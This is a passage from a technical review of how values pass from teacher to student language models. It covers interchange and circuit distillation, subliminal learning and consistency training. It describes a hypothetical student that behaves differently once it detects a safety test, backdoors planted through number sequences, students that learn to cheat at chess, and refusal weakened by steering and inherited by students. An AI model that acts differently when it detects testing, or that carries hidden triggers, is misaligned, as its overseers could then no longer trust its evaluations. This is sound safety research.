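Interchange interventions can also reveal that the larger student in the earlier safety-test example does not act on the value feature v it copied from its teacher. It acts on the test-detecting feature u, which always agreed with v in training. Suppose the trainer takes a harmless request, with v = u = 1, and inserts v = −1 from a harmful one. The teacher now refuses, but the student still answers because u is still 1. The loss is therefore positive, even though both requests come from the training data. This works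 only if the trainer swaps v without u, because swapping the student's whole state would set both to −1 and the student would refuse, as the teacher does.

The benefit may also be limited to the parts of the network where the trainer makes swaps. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained language models to report signals in their own activations. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored well but failed when the researchers altered the signals directly. Adding these alterations to the training fixed the problem. The improvement carried over to new token positions, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

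### Using the teacher in place of a program

Interchange training in its original form needs a program that specifies the right output after every swap, and nobody can write such a program for honesty. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises interchange methods for requiring someone to propose an algorithm before studying the model, which limits the methods to tasks that people can specify completely.

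Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, removed this requirement by using a teacher network to supply the outputs. They made the same swap in teacher and student and penalised the difference between their predictions. For example, both models might read "I ate some [blank]" with one word's middle-layer state replaced by a state from a sentence about water. If the teacher then predicts "pizza" and the student "salad", the loss pushes the student towards "pizza".

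Their teacher was the 12-layer BERT, and the students had three or six layers copied from it. At each step they picked one student layer at random, paired it with one or more teacher layers, and swapped the states of 30% of the tokens. They added the new loss to the three that DistilBERT uses and trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows averages over 15 runs for the six-layer student.

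| Training | Perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE language tests | Question answering (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT losses | 15.69 | 75.80 | 70.23 |
| With swaps, middle layer only | 14.32 | 76.71 | 71.93 |
| With swaps, all layers | 13.59 | 76.67 | 71.96 |
| With swaps, all layers, also matching states after the swap | 13.45 | 77.14 | 71.94 |

The best GLUE result is 1.34 points above the baseline. Wu and colleagues report 1.77%, which is the relative gain. The gains are larger than the variation between runs, but the new method also uses more computation than the baseline because the swaps require extra passes through both models. The scores also don't measure how often the student responds to a swap as its teacher does.

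The main advantage of this method for transferring values is that the trainer doesn't need to know how the teacher represents them. Any disposition that affects the teacher's output after a swap contributes to the loss. But the trainer can choose which dispositions to include only by choosing the texts. If one text in a thousand is a harmful request and the trainer pairs texts at random, only about one pair in 500 combines a harmful request with some other text. The method also swaps a token's whole state, so it could miss a student like the one in the safety-test example.

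### Circuit Distillation

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) gives the trainer more choice over what the student learns. The trainer selects one ability, finds the teacher's circuit for it, and trains only the corresponding attention heads in the student. The teacher is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the students are the 1-billion and 3-billion versions.

The researchers tested two abilities. In the entity-tracking task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. In the theory-of-mind task, it reads a story about two characters and has to work out what one of them believes, often when that character couldn't see what the other did. The researchers first fine-tuned the teacher for each task. For entity tracking they trained it on arithmetic, which earlier work had found to strengthen the circuit that tracks entities,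 and for theory of mind they trained it on general instructions.

The method has three steps:

1. **Find the circuit.** For entity tracking, they replace a head's activation with one from a scrambled input and measure how much the probability of the right answer falls. They start with the heads that directly affect the answer and work backwards to those that supply them with information. For theory of mind, they measure the effect of each head separately and keep the most important ones.
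2. **Pair the heads.** They remove one head at a time by replacing its output with its average, and record the model's accuracy. Each student head is paired with the teacher head whose removal has the most similar result.
3. **Train the student.** The loss adds a CKA term for each pair to the usual loss on the teacher's answers: L = L_task + 0.5 Σ (1 − CKA). It compares the heads' outputs at the last token. Only the weights of the circuit heads change, which are 11% to 15% of the student's heads.

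The training itself uses a hint loss with a carefully chosen target and involves no swaps, so the guarantee that Geiger and colleagues proved doesn't apply.

The pairing rule is also cruder than it sounds. It measures both models' losses from the student's starting accuracy, which then cancels out:

d = |P_S(without student head) − P_T(without teacher head)|

Because P is accuracy, the rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate, not heads whose removal lowers each model's accuracy by the same amount. On entity tracking, the larger student starts at 72% and the teacher at 85%, so a student head whose removal lowers accuracy by 5 points would be paired with a teacher head whose removal lowers it by 18.

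Even if removing a component from each model lowered performance equally, this would be weak evidence that the two components have the same function. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) reports that removing the attention heads that detect numerals lowered a teacher's performance by 33% and its student's by 88%, because the student relied on fewer heads. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a heuristic.

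The table gives accuracies for the 3-billion-parameter student. "Circuit alone" means that they disabled every attention head outside the circuit.

| Training | Entity tracking | Circuit alone | Theory of mind | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Whole model, outputs only | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Circuit heads, outputs only | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
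| Outputs and randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Outputs and whole layers | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Outputs and matched heads | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Matching the chosen heads worked best on both tasks. Random pairing made the student worse than no training, so beating it is weak evidence. Matching whole layers is a fairer comparison because it trains the same weights and differs only in what is matched. Matching the chosen heads scored 3 points higher than matching whole layers on entity tracking (p = 0.004) and 2 points higher on theory of mind, where the difference could be chance (p = 0.19). For the smaller student, the gains over whole layers were 3 and 5 points, both significant. These tests account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

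Training on outputs was still necessary. When the larger student learned only to match the paired heads, it scored 0.73 on entity tracking and 0.55 on theory of mind, about the same as or worse than before training. Fine-tuning it directly on the teacher's training data gave 0.83 and 0.66, slightly better than Circuit Distillation, so a developer who has that data may not need the method.

To test whether the mechanism itself had transferred, Wadhwa and colleagues looked inside the smaller student after training it on entity tracking.

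| Measure | Before training | Outputs only | Outputs and matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of the heads' causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA mainly confirms that the training did what it was designed to do, although it appeared on new prompts and only between paired heads. The last row is better evidence because the loss doesn't directly reward the correlation it reports, which is between each student head's effect on the student's answer and its partner's effect on the teacher's. That correlation is 0.55, but there are only 34 pairs, and treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.75. Two heads can also be equally important while carrying different information. An interchange intervention on both models would test more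 directly whether paired heads carry the same information.

### Whether any value has a circuit to copy

Wadhwa and colleagues' method requires access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit that plausibly contributes to the ability, and a student that already has a weak version of that ability. Otherwise, the student has no useful heads to pair with the teacher's. They also rule out very broad abilities such as general text prediction, whose circuit could span most of the model.

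Both tested abilities are skills rather than values. A model has to track what people believe both to inform them and to deceive them, so copying the circuit that tracks beliefs would transfer neither honesty nor dishonesty. A value that holds across many situations might have no compact circuit to copy.

Sycophancy is probably the best-mapped candidate. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a few attention heads carried the user's opinion to the last token several layers before the model retrieved its answer. Removing a small set of them eliminated most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the answer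 without naming it, or when the model had to write its own answer. Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" In Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found a similar circuit. In three models, resetting eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the cases in which a misleading cue had changed a correct answer. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they found that their circuit played only a modest role when the model wrote its own answers.

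Two of their other results suggest that training only the circuit heads could miss much of what makes one model more sycophantic than another. First, the heads already exist before post-training, and giving an aligned model the base model's query and output weights for them barely changed how often it gave in. Second, when Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of models from two training stages in six middle layers, below the heads that read the suggestion, each model's susceptibility moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

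Second, the circuit makes the model follow good suggestions as well as bad ones. In a small Gemma model, reducing attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its usual level removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions caused, but also 76% of the improvement from correct ones. An honest model needs to judge which suggestions to follow, and neither group has found a circuit for that.

The evidence on refusal is more mixed. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) swapped the outputs of heads that detect harm between harmful and neutral prompts. In five of six models, this changed how strongly a second group of heads pushed towards refusal, which suggests that the first group feeds into the second. But the experiment measured this internal signal rather than the model's decision. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tested whether swapping single heads changed the decision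 itself. The best heads reversed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and none of the 15 heads reversed any of ten refusals of harmful ones. Swapping single heads could miss a circuit that works as a group, but the researchers interpret the results as evidence that refusal is distributed across many layers.

The important components may not be attention heads. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes refusal circuits that consist mainly of MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Wadhwa and colleagues include such components in their definition but matched only heads in their experiments. The mapping of broader moral concerns is at an earlier stage. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests directions and features by steering but doesn't trace circuits.

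Model size is a further obstacle. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses head-by-head swaps to find attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying in models of up to 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion parameters and above, the procedure was too demanding for the available hardware. A developer would have to repeat this work for each value and each teacher.

No published study appears to have used Circuit Distillation to transfer refusal, honesty or any other value-like disposition. *SafeSteer* has a similar aim, but its student learns from outputs rather than from a circuit.

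A method from OpenAI comes closer in technique. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train a student whose weights are mostly zero, which makes its computations easier to follow. Learned maps called bridges translate between its activations and those of an ordinary teacher. The loss penalizes runs that start in one model and continue in the other if their predictions differ from the teacher's. In one test, they changed the student's feature for the type of quotation mark that opened a piece of text. When they translated this change into the teacher, it became much more likely to close the text with the other type. Gao and colleagues suggest training such a student on deception, refusal or goal-seeking. So far they have tried only simple Python tasks with four-layer models, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation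 as ordinary ones of similar ability.

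## What outputs alone already carry into the student

A trainer can copy a circuit only after someone has found it, but other dispositions pass from teacher to student without anyone looking for them, through outputs with no visible connection to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. It is relevant to anyone considering a hint loss because it shows how much of a teacher's internal state a student can pick up from outputs alone.

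### Teaching a preference with numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. The experimenters give a model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher, and they ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
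3. They train a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the cat.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues ran this experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. The student named the cat 2.0% of the time before training and 67.7% afterwards, on average over six runs. Whole personas can transfer in the same way. After training on numbers from a teacher with a pirate prompt, a student introduced itself as Captain Jack.

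The numbers can carry a preference because the system prompt slightly changes which ones the teacher picks. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested whether the link between preference and numbers is meaningful by adding random noise to a model's weights and then using the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken any association the model had learned from text, such as more nines because cats have nine lives, but the effect of training on the student's preferences became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. This was a single version of the experiment, but it suggests that the link is largely an accident of one set of weights, in which case a model with different weights would have no way to decode it.

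### The theorem about a shared start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. It assumes that teacher and student begin with the same weights, and it applies to a single small training step. The proof is short when the loss is squared error.

Let the teacher take one step that lowers some trait loss, changing its weights by Δ_T = −ε ∇L_trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that shows how the outputs on the student's training inputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then change by about J Δ_T. A student that takes one step towards these outputs, with learning rate η, changes its own weights by

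Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T, so Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. To a first approximation, the step lowers the trait loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever inputs the trainer uses.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at zero. Its liking for cats is w₁ + w₂, and its number score, which determines the number it writes next, is 2w₁ − w₂. Training the teacher to like cats moves its weights to (0.1, 0.1), which raises its liking to 0.2 and, as a side effect, its number score to 0.1. The student also starts with both weights at zero and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. With a learning rate of 0.1, its first step moves its weights to (0.02, −0.01), which raises its liking for cats to 0.01.

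If training continues until the student's number score equals the teacher's, the student's weights reach (0.04, −0.02) and its liking for cats reaches 0.02, a tenth of the teacher's. The theorem guarantees the direction of the change but not its size. If the student and teacher don't share a starting point, even the direction is uncertain. A student from another base might have the same formula for its number score but a liking for cats of w₁ + 3w₂. The same first step would lower that liking to −0.01.

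Real training takes many steps, and after the first one the student's weights are no longer the ones the theorem assumes. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked whether the effect lasts. Their network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of noise. Over 100 runs, it classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

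The student's gradient at each step had an average cosine of only 0.0075 with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. Removing the shared component from every step reduced accuracy to 10.1%, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. A trainer could in principle use this to block an unwanted trait with little effect on the intended training. However, computing the component to remove requires examples of the trait, so the method can't stop a trait that nobody suspects. A milder method, which keeps the student's outputs close to its original ones early in training, left accuracy at 49.0%.

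### What happens with a different base model

Subliminal learning fails almost completely when the two models have different starting weights. Blank and colleagues trained several students on number sequences from teachers that loved cats:

| Teacher | Student | Names the cat before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
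| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.2% |

For dogs and tigers, the OLMo teacher's students ended up below their starting rates. When OLMo was the student, its rate for dogs rose from 11.9% to 13.2%, and its rate for tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. Cloud and colleagues likewise saw no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026).

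The results across model sizes matter most in practice. Although the Qwen2.5 models belong to one family, a preference did not pass from the teacher to the smaller models or the larger one. A compressed model and a larger successor both differ in size from their teacher, so this hidden transfer would probably fail in both cases. A student built from some of its teacher's own layers, as DistilBERT was, may be an exception, but none of these studies tested one. The failure also applies only to data unrelated to the trait, since a student built on any base model can learn to praise cats from text that praises cats.

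### The student's activations move in the teacher's direction

Blank and colleagues argue that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a direction which shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when one adds it to the activations. They compute one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

v_teacher = average over x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average over x of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

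Here x is a request for numbers, h is the original model's residual stream at the marker that opens its reply, and h_student is the trained student's residual stream at that marker. The first vector is the average shift that the system prompt causes, and the second is the average shift that training causes.

Their similarity measure is the cosine between the two vectors, averaged over all layers. It rose steadily during training but stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. All the vectors come from number prompts, so they could look alike for reasons unrelated to the trait. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted the part that different traits share. Each student's vector still closely matched its own teacher's, and the similarity between different traits was typically near zero.

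Similarity alone doesn't show that the vector causes the preference, so they also intervened on both models:

- **In the student**, they replaced the component along v_student with the original model's component. This removed more than half of the trait.
- **In the original model**, adding v_student produced the trait without any training.
- **In the teacher**, they removed v_teacher while it wrote numbers under its cat-loving prompt. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.
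- **In a teacher without a trait prompt**, adding v_teacher was enough to pass the trait to a student.

Blank and colleagues used different layers and strengths in different tests. The results therefore show that a suitable vector exists for each purpose, which is weaker than showing that one vector explains everything. They also say the vector doesn't account for the whole effect. When they added v_teacher to the original model at one token position, it closed only 32% of the gap in predicting the prompted teacher's numbers.

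The theory predicts which preferences will pass to a student. The more often steering with v_teacher made the original Qwen model name an animal, the more often a trained student tended to name it (correlation 0.752 across 16 animals). Steering could not make the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences passed to a student.

A further test used teachers steered with random vectors that had no recognisable meaning. The students learned these vectors too, although their behaviour showed no new trait. So when teacher and student share a base model, training on the teacher's outputs can copy an internal shift whether or not the shift has a recognisable meaning.

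### Students copy the layer as well as the direction

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, used a teacher whose internal change they knew exactly. They trained a vector v until adding it made the model produce a chosen phrase, then added it to a band of the teacher's layers while the teacher wrote numbers. After training a student on the numbers, they measured how closely its shift at each layer l followed the vector:

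s_l = cos(average of [h_student − h_original] at layer l, v)

In four models from different families, the student's shift pointed in the same direction as v. Subtracting v from the teacher's activations instead of adding it generally reversed the student's shift. Moving the band to higher layers also moved the peak in the student higher. The numbers had carried information about roughly where in the network the teacher differed from the original model, which has to be specified by hand in a hint loss.

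The shift in activations was about as strong on unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of Bulgaria, as on questions about the trait. A value would need to be this consistent across questions, but a shift in activations may not change the model's behavior.

Hadley and Gultepe confirmed the result for steered teachers but not for prompted ones. A steered teacher's student showed a sharp peak in similarity to the vector at the steered layer, but a prompted teacher's student did not, even though its preference for cats had risen at least as much. The two papers differ on prompted teachers partly because Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector for the animal itself, extracted from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt caused on number prompts.

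Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained only a single vector on the numbers. This passed on the preference better than ordinary fine-tuning when the numbers came from a steered teacher, but failed when they came from a prompted one. A system prompt changes the attention patterns and the activations at every layer, and one vector at one layer may be too simple to reproduce this. The evidence for steering vector distillation is therefore strong for steered teachers and mixed for prompted ones.

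### The dispute over optimisers and full fine-tuning

Most of these students learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The matrix B has only r columns and A has only r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. Full fine-tuning updates every weight instead. The optimiser also varies. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for every weight, while adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's step separately.

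| Study | Teacher | LoRA with plain SGD | Full fine-tuning with an adaptive optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Steering vector | Not reported | Weaker transfer than with LoRA |
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | Transfer, according to Morgulis and Hewitt | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Trained steering vector | Transfer | Transfer |

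Blank and colleagues attribute SGD's failure to a few LoRA weights with very large gradients, which dominate the updates and hide the weak signal along v_teacher. Adam shrinks the steps for those weights. Even when they tuned the learning rates so that SGD and Adam reached similar losses, SGD transferred nothing. After searching over settings, Morgulis and Hewitt got SGD to work with learning rates of 0.3 to 1, compared with 0.0002 to 0.0009 for Adam. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the SGD result of Nief and colleagues with the same settings.

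The two groups disagree less about full fine-tuning than it first appears. Both found that a steered teacher can pass on its vector through full fine-tuning. The failures come from teachers with a system prompt, whose signal is probably weaker. Nief and colleagues also found that transfer peaks at a middle rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and called the whole effect an artefact of LoRA. Morgulis and Hewitt cite a later post by Feng (July 2026), which reports transfer at every rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data. Weak signals probably need favourable settings that strong ones don't, but nobody has settled whether plain SGD can reliably transfer a prompted preference.

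Nief and colleagues also raise a more serious doubt about whether these preferences resemble values. The wolf preference they tested didn't hold across situations, because it largely disappeared without one line of the system prompt. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. With the same prompt at test time, the student named the wolf up to 50.4% of the time. Without the prompt, a student of the same LoRA rank did so 12.9% of the time, close to the original model's 8.9%. For other animals, switching off the LoRA correction only at the tokens for the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

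### Skills, conditional behaviours and cheating

An animal preference is simple enough to induce with a prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested harder cases, always with a shared base model and data that they had filtered for any mention of the task:

| Trait | Data the student saw | Original model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a list of words | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% correct | 59.8% | 95.2% |
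| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | Not reported | 23.5% in French | 95.5% |
| Hacking a chess game instead of playing fairly | Number sequences | 10.9% of games | 58.3% | Nearly all games |

The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The students never answered in French when the prompt contained a male name or no name. They also applied the rule to female names that the teacher had not trained on, in 20.2% of cases. They had therefore learned both the condition and the behaviour from data that contained neither. In the chess experiment, students hacked in at most 7.3% of games when their teacher was unsteered or steered with random vectors. Training on numbers is therefore unlikely to have weakened the model's tendency to play by the rules by itself.

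Another experiment tested a skill that the student lacked entirely. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network from 50,000 examples, and its predictions explained 92% of the variance in those outputs. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's word lists and unrelated answers explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. For two other random networks, the students did slightly worse than the formula. The transfer worked only when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens. A student trained on the text alone learned the answer format but nothing about the function.

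These results limit the steering-vector explanation, because the students learned something that generalised better than a constant shift at one layer. Dubiński and colleagues trained the best single vector they could find for each skill, using labelled examples of the task itself. On the random network, the vector explained 39% of the variance, about the same as the student. When they shifted every input by half a unit, the vector's figure fell to 11%, while the student's fell only to 29%. In letter counting, the vector reached 48.8% accuracy but got no counts above ten right, while the student got 11.1% of them right.

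### How much passes, and how accurately

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* measures how transfer grows with the size of the change in the teacher. The researchers weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting its refusal direction at increasing strengths. They trained students on its answers to harmless prompts, then tested teachers and students on 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio is

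τ = (S_steered − S_control) / (T_steered − T_original)

T and S are the attack success rates against the teacher and the student. The control student learned from the unsteered teacher. A ratio of 0 means that none of the damage passed to the student, and a ratio of 1 means that all of it did.

| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | τ, Llama-2 | τ, Qwen2.5 |
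|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Transfer rose steadily in Qwen, while Llama's student stayed safe until its teacher had almost stopped refusing. This difference remains when teachers are compared by their behaviour instead of by strength, which may not mean the same thing in both models. A Llama teacher that complied with 45% of attacks hardly affected its student, while a Qwen teacher that complied with 23% doubled its student's compliance rate.

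The answers in this experiment were ordinary text, so unlike filtered numbers, they may have passed on some of the damage through their tone or content. The study also has no control with a random steering direction. Disturbing the teacher in other ways might also weaken a student's refusals, and the ratio would include that effect as transfer.

Training on a teacher's outputs often strengthens a similar trait in the student more than the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 related traits, such as a favourite colour, and measured how much the student's log-probability rose for each of the 30. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. The gains were concentrated among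 similar traits. This effect could matter more for values than for colours, since a cautious teacher might produce an evasive student.

### What a hint loss could add

None of these studies trains the student to match its teacher's hidden states, so any claim about how adding a hint loss would affect subliminal learning is an inference.

When the student and teacher share a base model, matching internal representations may add little. The two models already use the same coordinates, and training on outputs already moves the student's activations towards the teacher's at roughly the right layers. This fits the compression results, where matching hidden states usually helped less when the student began with the teacher's layers. Matching could still help, because the students acquired only part of their teachers' traits and sometimes showed a neighbouring trait more strongly. A hint loss would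 give them the teacher's exact shift in activations as a target on every input. If the trait is mostly one vector, the trainer could also add that vector to the student directly.

When the teacher and student have different base models, outputs on unrelated data carry almost nothing of the teacher's trait, and a hint loss has more to add. Transfer seems to fail because the models lack a shared set of coordinates, which a projector might supply. But the usual way of training a projector could easily fail too. Suppose a system prompt adds the same vector v to the teacher's state on every number prompt. If the projector includes a constant term c, the loss compares P h_S + c with h_T + v. Training can add v to c, which lowers the loss without changing the student. CKA would also miss the trait, because it subtracts each model's mean state before comparing them.

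A trainer could avoid this by fitting the projector on ordinary text, with no trait prompt, then freezing it. The loss on the prompted teacher's states would then fall only if the student's own activations moved. How well the projector translates the concept "likes cats" would determine whether they move in the direction that represents it in the student, so the text used to fit the projector would have to include that concept. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the failed transfer from Qwen2.5-7B to the 14-billion-parameter model with such a projector and comparing the result with the same training from a neutral teacher.

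If this worked, it would also remove a safeguard. A developer who trains a successor from a different base model is currently fairly well protected from traits hidden in unrelated data. A projector that translates the whole hidden state would transfer the teacher's unknown traits along with the ones the developer wants. To exclude the unknown traits, the developer would have to restrict the loss to chosen directions, which would require knowing which directions carry the wanted traits.

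## Training activations against training outputs on sycophancy and refusal

The experiments so far have mostly measured test scores, skills and planted preferences. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared activation training with output training on two behaviours that developers already try to control. They trained models not to adopt a user's mistaken answer and to resist jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply.

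A model often handles both situations correctly when nobody flatters or tricks it. Irpan and colleagues therefore used each model as its own teacher. Each training example pairs a clean prompt, which contains only the request, with a wrapped prompt, which adds a misleading cue such as the user's opinion or a role-playing scenario. The model should respond to both prompts in the same way.

### Two losses for the same pair of prompts

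Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's activations on the wrapped prompt match those of the original model on the clean one:

L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − h_θ₀,t,l(clean)‖²

Here h is the residual stream at token t and layer l, θ₀ are the weights before training, and θ are the current weights. The target is fixed, so training changes only how the model processes the wrapped prompt.

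The loss covers only the ending that the two prompts share, because training was unstable when Irpan and colleagues matched every token position. Suppose the clean prompt asks whether the capital of Australia is (A) Canberra or (B) Sydney, and the wrapped prompt puts "I'm fairly sure it's B" before the question. The question is worded identically in both, but in the wrapped prompt the model's attention heads can copy the user's opinion into the states for those words, which ACT penalises. If the opinion comes after the question, the shared ending is only the marker that closes every prompt, so the loss compares far fewer token positions.

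The rival method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues and trains only the output. The original model writes an answer y to the clean prompt, and the trainer then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt:

L_BCT = −Σ_k ln q_θ(y_k | wrapped prompt, y_1, …, y_(k−1))

ACT never uses an answer, and BCT places no constraint on the activations.

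### A teacher that is the model's earlier self

Using an earlier copy of the model as the teacher removes most of the obstacles to matching activations. The trainer needs no projector, and the student has enough capacity because it already produces the target activations when given the clean prompt.

But a model can't learn a disposition it lacks from an earlier copy of itself. Irpan and colleagues say that their methods make existing good behaviour more robust and don't add new behaviour. The experiment therefore tests whether supervising a model's internal representations helps a disposition hold across situations, which is part of faithful transfer. It doesn't test whether a disposition can pass from one model to another.

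A separate teacher model can pass its weaknesses to the student along with the behaviour the trainer wants. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, it became slightly more sycophantic, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. However, a separate teacher is not always worse. Training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a more recent model, reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks from 57.5% to about 13%, and the student still answered 85% of harmless requests that looked harmful.

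### Patching the activations before training them

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether activations from the clean prompt would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a wrapped prompt and patched in its activations from the clean prompt, as in an interchange intervention, until the model began to answer.

Without patching, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. Patching one middle layer raised this to 65%, and patching every layer raised it to 86%. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to mistakes the model would have made anyway, or to the model attending to the suggestion while it answered.

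Patching every layer simulates a model whose loss is zero over the whole prompt. Training achieved about 40% of the improvement from patching, raising resistance from 48.9% to 64.0%. One likely reason is that the loss covers only the shared ending, so the model can still use the states at the cue when it answers. Training only the second half of the layers raised resistance to 60.0%.

### Sycophancy

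For the main test, Irpan and colleagues added suggested wrong answers to MMLU questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer and how accurately it answered the questions without suggestions.

| Model | Avoided suggestion: untrained | ACT | BCT | MMLU accuracy: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
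| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Overall, the two methods tied. ACT did better on three models and BCT on two, usually only slightly. On Gemini, the most capable of the five, ACT's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

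This is a narrow test of sycophancy. A wrong answer counts as resistance if the user didn't suggest it, and the format excludes the vaguer kinds of flattery that appear in conversation.

### Jailbreaks

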